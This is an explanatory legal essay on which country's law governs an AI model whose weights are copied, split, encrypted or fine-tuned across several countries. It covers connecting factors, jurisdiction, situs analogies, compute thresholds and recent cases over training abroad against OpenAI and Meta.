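# Where an AI Model Is Located in Law When Its Weights Are Copied Across Countries

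## Weights, copies and the meanings of jurisdiction

Asking where an AI model is located in law means asking which country's rules govern it when copies sit on computers in several countries. Governments now write rules aimed at models themselves, and each rule needs a fact that ties a case to the government that made the rule. Lawyers call this fact a connecting factor, and it may be a place, an act or somebody's nationality. A factory has an obvious connecting factor because it stands in one country and its owner cannot move it quickly, whereas a model has several at once, often pointing to different countries.

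### What a model is, and how fast it moves

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the publisher's legal blog, describes a model as two stored files: a small run file, which sets out the architecture (the arrangement of calculations the model performs), and a much larger file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Computers adjust the weights over weeks or months while processing the training data, and the finished weights are the product of that time and expense. Anyone who has the weights and code for the architecture can run the model. The code doesn't have to be the developer's own, because the weights work with any run file that has the same architecture.

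The size of the larger file depends on how many weights there are (engineers usually count them as "parameters") and how much space each one takes. For one trillion parameters at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves the whole model in a little over thirteen minutes if nothing else uses the line. A link a tenth as fast takes a little over two hours. This is a realistic size for a model, since the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, or about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs model releases, put the published files at 1.56 terabytes. A traveller could carry them across a border on a pocket-sized drive, and the faster link would transfer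 them in about 21 minutes.

Copying also leaves the original where it was. Unlike a company that ships a machine from Virginia to Singapore, a company that sends weights has the same numbers in both places, and neither set is more "the model" than the other. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developers can trivially move a model between countries, while the legality of its training or deployment differs from one country to the next. Its example is a model whose developer trained it on EU residents' personal data, probably in breach of EU data protection law. If somebody else then adapts that model for a local purpose, it is unclear how an EU regulator should treat that person. Older, single-purpose systems raised the problem less often because their makers typically kept the data and the computers in one country.

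### Four events that can happen in four countries

Training produces the weights. Storage keeps a copy of them on a disk. Inference runs the trained model on an input to produce an output. Use follows when a person or another program acts on that output, perhaps weeks later and far away.

The four are not fully independent. Inference needs a copy of the weights close to the chips that do the calculating, so every place of inference is also a place of storage, at least while the model runs. But a backup copy can sit on a disk for years without anyone running it, so not every place of storage is a place of inference. A user far from the chips never receives the weights. Only the query and the reply travel between them, and these are tiny compared with the terabyte of weights.

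In a hypothetical example, a company incorporated in Delaware trains a model in two data centres, one in Texas and one in Norway. It keeps copies of the finished weights in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. A firm in Brazil sends queries to the Singapore copy and builds a report from the output, and a business in Germany relies on the report. In a variant, the company also publishes the weights for anyone to download.

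In the main version, the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it over a network and the weights stay on servers that the provider chooses. The Delaware company can move the Brazilian firm's traffic from Singapore to Ireland without telling anyone, and it can cut off the firm's access. In the variant, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run on their own infrastructure (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The Brazilian firm could then run the model in São Paulo, and the developer might never learn of it.

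A developer can host a model and also publish its weights. Moonshot AI does both with Kimi K3, selling access through its own servers, and Willison found seven other providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Moonshot keeps some legal control through the Kimi K3 licence, under which a business that sells the model as a service and earns more than 20 million dollars in twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The licence can be enforced through contracts and courts, but it gives Moonshot no technical means of disabling other people's copies. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) notes that nobody can recall stolen weights once they have left the developer's control, and the same is true of weights that a developer gives away.

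A model may also have no outside users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This goes beyond development because the organisation already uses the system for useful work. An internal system can also be riskier than the public version. For example, an internal research system might be able to change the company's production systems, which an external chatbot built on the same weights cannot do. If the Delaware company's engineers used the Virginia copy for a year before any customer did, the model would have places of training, storage and inference in that year but no buyer. A rule that depends on a sale or a release could fail to cover it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers such use.

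### Making a rule, judging a case, compelling obedience

"Jurisdiction" is one word for three powers, and much confusion about AI and borders comes from running them together. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, separates them. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's ability to make its law applicable to persons, conduct or interests. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to subject persons or things to its courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish the lack of it. ("State" here means a country; Delaware and Texas are states only in the American sense.)

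If Germany passes a law making developers liable for false statements in AI-written reports that people in Germany rely on, it is prescribing. If the German business sues the Delaware company in Berlin and wins, the court has adjudicated. The judgment may still be worth very little at this stage if the company has no office, bank account or server in Germany. German police may not take the disks from the Singapore data centre on their own authority, because officers of one state may investigate or arrest in another only with its consent. The American Society of International Law applies the same limit to the United States, which may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment even where it had the right to make the rule and try the case. Conversely, a state can enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its own soil even where it could not have made the rule itself.

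Countries sometimes consent in advance to enforce each other's judgments. Dodge (2018), in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)*, notes that EU law requires member states to enforce one another's judgments against defendants from outside the Union, even when the first court claimed jurisdiction on a ground that other countries consider excessive. A civil judgment from Berlin might therefore be enforced against the company's servers in Ireland, but not against those in Singapore.

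The place of enforcement is not always obvious. In the dispute between the United States and Microsoft over a warrant for stored data, the order went to a company inside the United States, but the data were in Ireland. Dodge, who helped to draft the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's current summary of the law in this field, considers the enforcement domestic, chiefly because none of the foreign governments that filed briefs, including Ireland, called it extraterritorial. His argument relies on those governments' silence on this point, and the case concerned handing over a copy of some data. They might object if an American order required the deletion or disabling of weights in Ireland that Irish customers were using.

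Courts face fewer international limits than police do. Dodge argues that customary international law (the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty) hardly restricts jurisdiction to adjudicate, apart from rules such as the immunity of foreign states. Austen Parrish, another American law professor, disputed that reading. Domestic law often sets tighter limits in practice. The US Constitution, for instance, allows a court to hear a case against an absent defendant only if the defendant has certain "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits.

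### The grounds on which a state may prescribe

A state may make rules about a matter if it has a "genuine connection" to that matter. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) presents this as a change from the more permissive approach in the *Lotus* case, an international judgment of 1927, and contrasts rule-making with enforcement, which remains strictly territorial. Most such rules rest on one of four kinds of connection.

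**Territory** is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. Section 408 of the Restatement (Fourth), which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, covers persons, property and conduct within a state's borders. The older wording in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* is more suggestive for weights. It covers conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" in the territory, which would fit a training run split between Texas and Norway. It also covers interests in things present there, which would fit a stored copy of the weights if a set of numbers counts as a "thing".

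Under the **effects** doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory. The doctrine is used mostly in competition law, where many states punish price-fixing agreed abroad if it raises prices for their own consumers. Justice Holmes gave an early American version in 1911, writing that a state may punish an absent wrongdoer "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power", a condition that still matters. A related basis, objective territoriality, requires one element of the conduct itself to occur inside the country. If German law made the reader's reliance part of the wrong, Germany could claim jurisdiction based on territory as well as effects.

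**Nationality** lets a state regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. The United States sometimes determines a company's nationality by its place of incorporation, sometimes by its principal place of business and sometimes by both. The Delaware company therefore keeps its connection to the United States when it operates its data centre in Norway.

**Protection of the state** covers foreign conduct against a state's security or a few other basic interests, classically espionage and counterfeiting. Kurosaki shows that governments increasingly treat weights as national security assets. That argument is about cyber intrusion, not the power to prescribe, but it would help a state that wanted to punish the theft of weights from a server abroad. It would help much less with setting ordinary safety standards for foreign models, because the class of protected interests is narrow.

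The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists two further grounds, the nationality of the victim and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and torture. Neither has an obvious part in the example. The other four already give every country in it something to plead:

| Country | What happens there | Grounds it could plead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Incorporation, part of the training, one stored copy | Nationality, territory |
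| Norway | Part of the training | Territory |
| Ireland | One stored copy | Territory |
| Singapore | One stored copy, inference | Territory |
| Brazil | The customer sends queries and writes the report | Territory, nationality of the customer |
| Germany | A business relies on the report | Effects, perhaps territory |

No rule of customary international law ranks these claims. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 called for each state to weigh its interests against those of other states and refrain from regulating where that would be unreasonable. The US Supreme Court found such case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable", and the Restatement (Fourth) dropped it as an international duty because state practice did not support it. The Transnational Litigation Blog explains that several states may lawfully regulate the same conduct, and that the main limits on a law's reach come from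 the country that made it.

In the United States, the main limit of this kind is the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which courts do not apply a federal statute abroad unless Congress has clearly said so. The Supreme Court restated the test in two steps in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026). Courts first ask whether the text unmistakably applies to foreign conduct. If it does not, they ask whether the provision focuses on domestic or foreign conduct. An American statute on "training a model" that did not mention foreign countries would therefore probably reach the data centre in Texas but not the one in Norway, even though international law would let Congress cover both.

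The example does not settle which connection should count for which rule. A rule against dangerous training runs and a rule about false reports may attach to different places. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the EU AI Act starts from another connection, the placing of a model on the Union's market. The state with the best claim to write a rule may also be unable to reach a server, an office or a bank account. In the open-weight variant, copies may soon exist in other countries without the company's knowledge, on machines whose owners have no obligations to it. Does any one of these places give a state both the right to regulate the model and the power to enforce the regulation?

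## Can a file held in many countries have one legal location?

A thing's *situs* is the place where the law treats it as being located. A house has an obvious situs, but courts have had to choose one for things that move or have no physical form, and their choice has often depended on why the location mattered. *Against Data Exceptionalism* (Woods, 2016) quotes a warning from the Restatement (Third) that the law may place one intangible asset in several countries, depending on the question, and sometimes in none. A tax office and a criminal court can both be right in placing the same asset in different countries.

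The law could plausibly locate a model wherever there is a copy of its weights, or where its controller is. It could also treat the model as having no location, and locate acts and persons instead.

### Copies, controllers and acts

If a model is located wherever a copy is, the Delaware company's model is in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore, and also in Texas and Norway if the training machines still hold the weights. This answer fits what police can do, since every copy sits on a drive that officers can carry away. It assumes that a set of numbers counts as a thing, and American courts have split on that in insurance cases that Woods collects. One federal appeals court held that a former employee who deleted a company's files had caused physical damage. A California court held that a company whose drives were wiped but unharmed had lost only information.

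The bigger problem is that an idle copy in Ireland counts as much as the Singapore copy that serves the Brazilian firm. Germany has no claim because it has no copy, even though a business there relies on the output. The company can also add a country to the list, or remove one, in about 15 minutes.

Locating the model where its controller is gives a single, more stable answer, which here is the United States, because the company is there. Google and Facebook argued for this test for their users' data, while Microsoft argued for the location of the server. Woods thinks each was wrong to treat its own test as the only one. The controller test is attractive because a controller can obey an order, but several parties can share control. The company may rent its Singapore machines from a cloud firm that can switch them off, while an engineer in London holds the passwords. English lawyers have met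 the same difficulty with crypto-assets. 3VB's *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published* (2026) describes a panel of lawyers and technologists whose only task was to explain how people exercise factual control over such assets. In the open-weight variant, the Brazilian firm fully controls its own copy in São Paulo, as does everyone else who downloads the weights.

The remaining option is to consider where people acted instead of where the model is. The relevant acts are the training, the copying, the Brazilian firm's report and the German business's reliance on it. Each has a location, or at least there is a stronger case for giving it one than for giving the model one. Woods cites another scholar, Simowitz, who would treat all intangible assets this way, on the grounds that a fictional legal location helps nobody and a court with power over a person can order that person to produce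 the asset. An American appeals court did roughly this in 1984, when it upheld an order for a bank's records abroad even though producing them would break foreign law.

Acts can also cross borders. *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (Daskal 2015) discusses two cases in which American border agents shot people on the Mexican side. The courts placed the seizure in Mexico, where the victims were, not where the agents stood. When someone in Brazil queries a model in Singapore, it isn't clear which country corresponds to the victim's location. The location of copies also still matters under this approach, because anyone who wants to seize a disk has to know where it is.

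### Ships, companies, debts and bitcoins

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under the flag of one state, which has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but in practice owners with little connection to Panama or Liberia register ships there. Without a flag state, no state's law would clearly apply on board on the high seas, because they belong to no state. Practically every server, however, is on some state's territory, so weights copied across countries can fall under several states' laws at once. A ship in a foreign port is a closer match, because the port state's law applies there alongside the flag state's.

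Companies have no physical body, and English and American law generally locate them by their place of incorporation. German law traditionally looked to the real seat, the place from which the company is actually run, although EU law has forced it to recognise companies formed in other member states. The place of incorporation is easy to check, but companies can also easily choose it. A real seat is harder to fake, but also harder to prove. Locating a model by its controller involves the same trade-off. However, a company exists only because some state's law created it, which is a good reason to look to that state, and this reason doesn't apply to models because no state's law creates them.

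Courts usually place a debt where the debtor resides because, as Woods notes, that is typically where someone can do something about it. They place shares where the company was incorporated, regardless of where the paper certificate is kept. Yet when an owner sells shares at a profit, both the owner's home state and the company's state may tax the gain. The reasoning behind the debt rule applies fairly well to hosted weights, and would point to the company that can cut off access or the data centre that can shut the model down. Once the company publishes the weights, no one has that kind of control over them.

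Crypto-assets look like the closest match to copied model weights. A bitcoin is an entry in a ledger, and thousands of computers around the world keep matching copies of that ledger, none of them the official one. English judges have mostly been willing to give such assets a legal location. In *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026), the High Court saw no difficulty in treating stolen crypto-assets as located where their owner resides, according to Natoff's *Home Advantage* (2026). This was an interim ruling on a freezing order, so the claimants needed only a "good arguable case". Lawyers don't fully agree on what the leading earlier case, *Ion Science* (2020), decided. RPC's *Cryptocurrency* (2026) treats it as a holding on situs, or legal location, while Natoff writes that the court considered the point without ruling on it.

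Holding the asset doesn't decide whose law applies to it, either. British authorities seized more than 61,000 bitcoins linked to a fraud on Chinese investors. Caixin's *U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026) explains that under British law some 16,000 victims might have claimed property rights in the coins, which have risen greatly in value. The court has since chosen Chinese law. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that this choice improves Britain's chances of keeping the money.

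The Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that recommends law reforms there, has gone further than the judges. It starts from "omniterritoriality", the Vienna law professor Matthias Lehmann's term for phenomena with "simultaneous and equally valid connections to jurisdictions all over the world" (quoted in Stevens & Bolton, *Empowering crypto fraud victims*, 2025). In a consultation paper of June 2025, the Law Commission (2025) provisionally proposed that in sufficiently decentralised cases courts should stop looking for the one applicable law, because finding it would not produce a just result. Judges would instead weigh a range of factors, including what the parties legitimately expected and perhaps the terms of the software protocol they had joined. Lehmann (2025), in *Digital Assets and PIL*, calls the proposal groundbreaking. The consultation closed in September 2025,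 and the Law Commission says it will publish a final report in 2026 (*Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*).

It would not cover most models anyway, because the Commission confines it to wholly decentralised ledgers. The Commission finds "permissioned" ledgers, where an operator decides who may take part, much less troublesome, and a hosted model likewise has an operator. An open-weight model has no operator, but the legal problem is easier than for a bitcoin because copies of the weights are not linked. The computers that keep a ledger must agree on a single record, so when somebody spends a coin, every copy changes. If the firm in São Paulo alters its copy of the weights, the copy in Singapore stays as it was.

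A published model is therefore more like a novel than a bitcoin. A novel has no single location, but each printed copy does, and copyright exists separately in each country that grants it. A court deciding who owns a bitcoin has to choose between rival claimants to one thing, while a regulator can deal with one copy of the weights, and one operator, at a time. The regulator also doesn't have to choose which country's law to apply, because it can apply only its own country's statute. One of the Commission's smaller ideas, a free-standing court order to help victims find out where stolen tokens went, may be more useful for models, because finding the copies is also the first problem when weights are stolen.

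### Is data different?

Daskal and Woods, both American law professors, were arguing about police and surveillance powers over e-mails and other customer data, in the shadow of the Microsoft dispute over data in Ireland. Daskal's starting point is that territorial rules work only if people can tell "here" from "there" and the difference matters. The argument then runs through five features of data:

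1. **Mobility.** Data crosses borders at great speed, by routes that its users neither choose nor know. People who keep property abroad have accepted foreign law to some degree, but a person whose e-mail happens to pass through France has not.
2. **Divisibility.** Providers copy data to several countries and sometimes split one database between them. Its location becomes easy to manipulate and at times hard even to define.
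3. **Location independence.** The user, the data and the official who wants the data can all be in different places. FBI agents in Seattle once copied files from a computer in Russia without leaving their desks. An American court treated the search as taking place abroad, and Russia filed criminal charges against one of the agents.
4. **Intermingling.** One bundle of data may belong to many people in many countries.
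5. **Third-party control.** A company, and not the user, decides where the data sits.

Daskal concludes that where data is at a given moment should not determine privacy rights or police access. This doesn't mean that borders are irrelevant, and Daskal also warns that a state may violate another state's sovereignty by copying data from its territory.

Woods answers that none of these features of data is new. Banks wire money between countries instantly, and courts can still locate it. Banks also divide and mix deposits, so a customer who deposits two five-dollar bills doesn't expect the same bills back. People have long held offshore accounts and foreign shares while living far away. In one respect data is easier to locate than a debt, which has no physical presence, because data is always on some drive that a state can seize. Google evidently thought the physical location mattered when it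 kept customer data in Taiwan and Singapore, out of reach of the Chinese authorities. Woods concludes that the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction still work, and that several states will often be able to invoke them at once.

Clopton's *Data Institutionalism* called Woods's link to older puzzles a conceptual advance, while *Against 'Against Data Exceptionalism'* (2016) objected that Woods had conflated different jurisdictional questions. Daskal's *Borders and Bits* again discussed the flaws of applying old rules directly to data, and added that the companies managing the data increasingly control whose rules apply.

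Neither author was writing about weights, and the premises fare differently there:

| Premise | Hosted weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data moves fast, by routes its owner doesn't choose | Fast, but the developer chooses | Fast, and nobody keeps track |
| Data is easy to copy and divide | True | True |
| The user may be far from the data | True | True only if somebody hosts a copy |
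| Data mixes many people's property | Mostly false | Mostly false |
| An outside company decides where the data sits | False for the developer, true for its customers | False for anyone who runs a copy at home |
| Every copy is on a physical drive | True | True |
| A court can give orders to whoever controls the data | True for all the copies together | True for one copy at a time |

Daskal's point about consent largely doesn't apply to hosted weights. The Brazilian firm may not know where the model runs, but safety rules would mostly bind the developer, which does know. A company that deliberately stores its most valuable property in Singapore can hardly complain that it didn't expect Singaporean law to apply. Daskal's point about manipulation becomes stronger, because a developer can choose Ireland for its laws, whereas an e-mail may end up there by accident of network traffic.

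Woods's argument is weakest on copying. Woods concedes that data can be in several places at once, while debts and money cannot, but holds that this "does not necessarily change the core of the territoriality analysis". Woods supports this with a patent dispute over digital files that a Texas company received from Pakistan, in which an appeals court held that the files were not "articles" under an old tariff law. That ruling interpreted one word in one statute, so it gives the claim little support.

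Copying matters little for the problem Woods had in mind, because police who want evidence need only one copy, but a safety regulator who wants to stop a dangerous model has to reach every copy. If Singapore seizes its copy, the Delaware company can serve Brazil from Ireland the same afternoon. Woods has a good fallback for hosted weights, which is to order the company to shut the model down everywhere. Once the weights are published, the company can no longer obey such an order, and each state can act only against the operators and machines inside its own borders.

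### Split, encrypted and fine-tuned copies

Suppose the Delaware company deletes every full copy and splits the model between two servers. A model calculates in successive layers, so the first half of the layers could be stored in Norway and the second half in Ireland. Neither half could run the model alone. For each word or piece of a word, the Norwegian server would send the Irish one only the intermediate results. If these were 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, they would take up 20 kilobytes, compared with half a terabyte for the weights. The distance between the servers would slow the model down.

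Woods is reassured by experts who told the court in the Microsoft case that splitting an individual's e-mail account between countries is impractical. But according to Daskal's footnotes, the court also heard that splitting is useful for very large files. Model weights are very large files, so that second point applies to them.

A model split between Norway and Ireland is still the same model, since the same inputs produce the same outputs. Daskal notes that the rule for tangible property would locate each part separately. Under that rule, half a model is in each country, and a ban on possessing "a model" might cover neither half. It makes more sense to say that the company runs the model in both countries, because a substantial part of the conduct takes place in each. Either country can stop the split model by seizing the half on its soil, which neither could do if each held a full copy.

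Suppose the Singapore copy is encrypted and the key is in Virginia. The file is unusable without the key, but anyone who has the key can recover the original exactly, so it is still a copy of the same model. Locating the model by its key would be a mistake, because that test would be even easier to manipulate than one based on the weights. A typical key is only 256 bits long, short enough to read out over the telephone.

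Still, the key greatly affects control. Solicitors Journal's *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li* (2026) reports a claim that a man's estranged wife secretly recorded him to learn the phrase protecting his bitcoins, then used it to move 2,323 of them. A thief of model weights would need the file as well as the key. Singapore can therefore destroy the copy or keep it out of use but cannot run or inspect it, while an American court can order the company to hand over the key. If the company uses chips in Singapore to answer queries, they will ordinarily need the decrypted weights, and Singapore will then have a working copy on its soil. A rule about inference doesn't need to mention the key, but a rule about storage could sensibly treat an encrypted copy more leniently than a working one.

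**Fine-tuning** is the hardest of these cases because it puts the model's identity in doubt as well as its location. It means training a model further, usually on a small dataset, to change its behaviour. If the Brazilian firm downloads the published weights and fine-tunes them in São Paulo, adjusting all of them slightly, almost none of the new file will match the original bit for bit, yet the new model will keep most of the original's abilities. A test of exact identity would be useless to a regulator, since anyone could defeat it by changing a single number. Treating every model derived from the original as the same model would be too broad, because the Delaware company would then be answerable for whatever strangers did to its work.

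Often the firm wouldn't touch the original weights at all. It would train a small add-on, called an adapter, that corrects the model's calculations as they happen. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a common design uses two thin grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000:

2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, against 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000

The adapter is about a third of one per cent the size of the model it modifies. It could be stored in São Paulo while the original weights stay on a server in Ireland. The modified model, like the split one, would then run only when the two parts are used together.

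Whether the derivative is "the same model" must depend on the rule's purpose. If a law restricts models that can help someone build a weapon, and the original has that ability, the derivative should count as the same model until somebody shows that fine-tuning removed it. If a law concerns false statements about people, and the firm's own training data caused them, it makes more sense to treat the derivative as a new model with a new maker. Its location is easier to settle because the copy, the firm that controls it and the act of fine-tuning are all in São Paulo, so all three answers are Brazil. Texas and Norway are part of the model's history, but whether the place of training can justify regulating what people later build from the weights is a separate question.

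## The place of training, and choosing it to avoid rules

While a training run is under way, the host country has about as strong a claim to regulate it as any state could have. The conduct takes place on its territory, its inspectors can visit the building, and it can order the power off. The claim weakens once the run ends, because the weights can leave the country in minutes and only past conduct remains to regulate. In the running example, the United States and Norway could each fine the Delaware company for how it trained the model in their data centres. But hosting the training would not by itself give either country much of a case for telling a firm in São Paulo what it may build from the published weights, since the firm does nothing in either country.

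### Copies, chips and computation

The law can regulate training in several ways. Developers copy enormous amounts of text and images, and copyright owners can generally forbid copying. Developers also need thousands of specialised chips, most of which American companies design, and American export rules still apply to these chips abroad. The computation in a training run can also be measured, so a legislature can attach legal duties to any run above a set number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training).

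A computation threshold needs a rule about what to count. Suppose the Delaware company adds a third data centre, in Japan, and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that all three host countries require a safety report for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The company divides the work like this:

| Country | FLOP performed there | If the law counts domestic computation | If the law counts the whole run |
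|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 × 10²⁴ | No report | Report |
| Norway | 7 × 10²⁴ | No report | Report |
| Japan | 5 × 10²⁴ | No report | Report |

If the laws count only domestic computation, the company reports to nobody, even though the run uses twice the threshold. If they count the run's total computation, the company reports to all three countries.

Splitting a run this way adds little time if the sites take turns. The company trains in Texas until it has used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sends the partly trained model to Norway, and later sends it on to Japan. To resume training, the next site needs the weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which together take up about 14 bytes per weight in a common set-up. For a trillion weights that is 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link moves in a little over three hours. Two transfers therefore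 add about six hours to a run that may last months.

Splitting a training run across countries to stay under a compute threshold gets harder as runs grow. If each country's share must be below 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least three countries, and a run of 2 × 10²⁶ needs at least 21. Legislators have mostly avoided the problem. The EU AI Act's thresholds use cumulative computation, and California's 2025 law on frontier models adds later fine-tuning to the original run.

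A country that counts the whole training run still needs a connecting factor. Japan can reasonably ask about the whole run because a quarter of it takes place there, but a country with no data centre, no customers and no tie to the company has no basis for asking. Japanese officials can measure only the quarter in Japan. For the rest, they would depend on the company's records, which they could demand by threatening to close the Japanese site.

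Splitting the run also complicates the company's copyright position. Each site needs at least temporary copies of the data it trains on, so three countries' copyright laws apply instead of one.

### Foreign training in court

Most court cases about foreign training concern copying. In November 2024, a group of Canadian news publishers, including Torstar, The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario for training its models on their articles. OpenAI answered that it had no location or business in the province and that the crawling and training took place elsewhere, as Karadeglija (2025) reported for The Canadian Press. A year later, the Ontario Superior Court held that it could hear the case.

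The court did not have to decide where the training happened. Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, explains that a claimant must show a recognised link between the dispute and the province, after which the defendant may try to show that the link is too weak. Justice Kimmel found three links:

- Some of the OpenAI companies carried on business in Ontario, by crawling Canadian sites, advertising, and selling to Ontario users.
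- The publishers had a "good arguable case" that some of the infringement took place in Ontario.
- The parties had arguably made contracts there, through the terms of use on the publishers' websites.

Kimmel dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies and let them continue against six. Sookman criticises the finding on business because it rests on purely virtual activity, while later Supreme Court of Canada decisions require a physical presence. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), so the suit proceeds.

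This settles only whether the court can hear the case. OpenAI had also argued that Canada's Copyright Act does not apply to activities outside Canada. The law firm Cassels notes that Kimmel declined to address this argument on a procedural motion because it goes to the merits. OpenAI can raise it again, and Sookman cites Federal Court decisions that would help. In those decisions, whether someone infringed the right of reproduction depended only on where they fixed the copy in material form. On this view, a company that copies a Canadian article onto a server in Iowa does not infringe Canadian copyright.

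Eleven days after the Ontario appeal, the Federal Court struck out a class action that four authors had brought against Meta. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) explains that the court did so because Meta did the copying and training for its Llama models in the United States. Similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta has made the same argument. The two rulings are compatible, since the Ontario courts asked whether they had power over the defendant and the Federal Court asked whether the statute covered the copying. The second question will matter most to the publishers' copyright claim. Their contract claim might survive if the copyright claim fails, although OpenAI argues that the Copyright Act displaces it.

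The Delhi High Court has been more willing to apply its own country's statute. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI there over both training and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI replied that it had trained its models on servers outside India. According to Mondaq, it relied on the English case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, where, for the same reason, the claimant had not pressed a training claim. Justice Amit Bansal rejected the argument on 24 July 2026. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), an analysis by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, reports the court's reasoning that storage on the American server was merely the "terminal step" in a chain that began with access to the articles from India, and that the statute does not require a court to disregard the earlier steps. Otherwise, the court reasoned, infringers could evade Indian law by putting their servers abroad.

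The worry about evasion is fair, but the chain is a loose test. People can open most websites from anywhere, and a crawler in Virginia may fetch an Indian article from a temporary copy that a delivery network keeps there. It is then hard to say what has happened in India, apart from harm to an Indian owner. The court had firmer grounds for hearing the case, because ANI has its head office in Delhi and OpenAI markets ChatGPT to users there, but those facts do little to establish whether Indian law covers a copy made in America. The ruling is also provisional, and AZB & Partners point out that the Act's application to all aspects of overseas training remains open for trial.

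OpenAI lost its argument about location, but Bansal still refused ANI an interim injunction because the training was, on a first view, fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, explains that the judge first treated even temporary electronic storage as reproduction, so OpenAI needed the exception. The judge then decided three questions in OpenAI's favour: whether it had confined its use to training, whether it competed with ANI or harmed ANI's legitimate commercial interests, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. ANI appealed, and Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*, reports that the court took up the appeal on 15 September. ANI objects that Indian law provides for "fair dealing" and not the American "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge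 to copyright ruling* (2026).

So far, training abroad has not kept OpenAI out of court in either country where it made that argument, but Meta has won a case because it trained abroad.

### The argument for training somewhere lenient

Meta's victory is what Rättzén (2025), in *Location Is All You Need*, would lead one to expect. Rättzén argues that international copyright law has a loophole, and the argument needs three premises:

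1. Countries have different rules on training.
2. Developers can move their training to a country of their choice.
3. They can sell the finished model anywhere, including in countries that would have forbidden the training.

If all of these are true, a strict country loses the training and gets the model anyway.

Copyright rules on training differ between countries. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone, including a company, use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the expression in them. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. The user must have lawful access to the works, but an owner cannot remove the permission by contract. In the EU, the 2019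 copyright directive allows companies to mine text and data only if the owner has not reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice. A German newspaper that posts such a notice can therefore object to training in Germany, but the notice alone would not give it grounds to object to training in Singapore.

Training data is easy to move between countries. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read), at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which the 10-gigabit link can transfer in about 13 hours. Changing which country's law applies to the training may be harder. If other courts adopt the Delhi court's chain, a developer that trains in Singapore on articles from India is still subject to Indian law. Under the approach of Canada's Federal Court it is not, and developers can still use Rättzén's loophole.

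A developer can sell the finished model everywhere unless the legal problem with its training also applies to the weights. If the copying took place lawfully in Singapore, ordinary German copyright law does not prohibit it. A German copyright owner would have to show that the weights contain a copy of the work or that the model reproduces it in its outputs. A country needs a new kind of rule to act against the training itself when it happened abroad.

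### The EU's answer and the sovereignty objection

The EU AI Act imposes a copyright duty based on access to the EU market, so a developer cannot avoid this duty by moving its data centre. Under Article 53(1)(c), anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on that market must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends this to all such providers "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. Its stated aim is to stop anyone gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards.

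Rättzén doubts that this fits with norms of territoriality, which are supposed to respect foreign sovereignty. Japan has decided that its public interest favours free data analysis. If a company trains a model in Osaka on works that Japanese law lets it use, the EU can still penalise it in the European market. Other markets could add their own conditions, and the developer would face several conflicting laws about a single training run.

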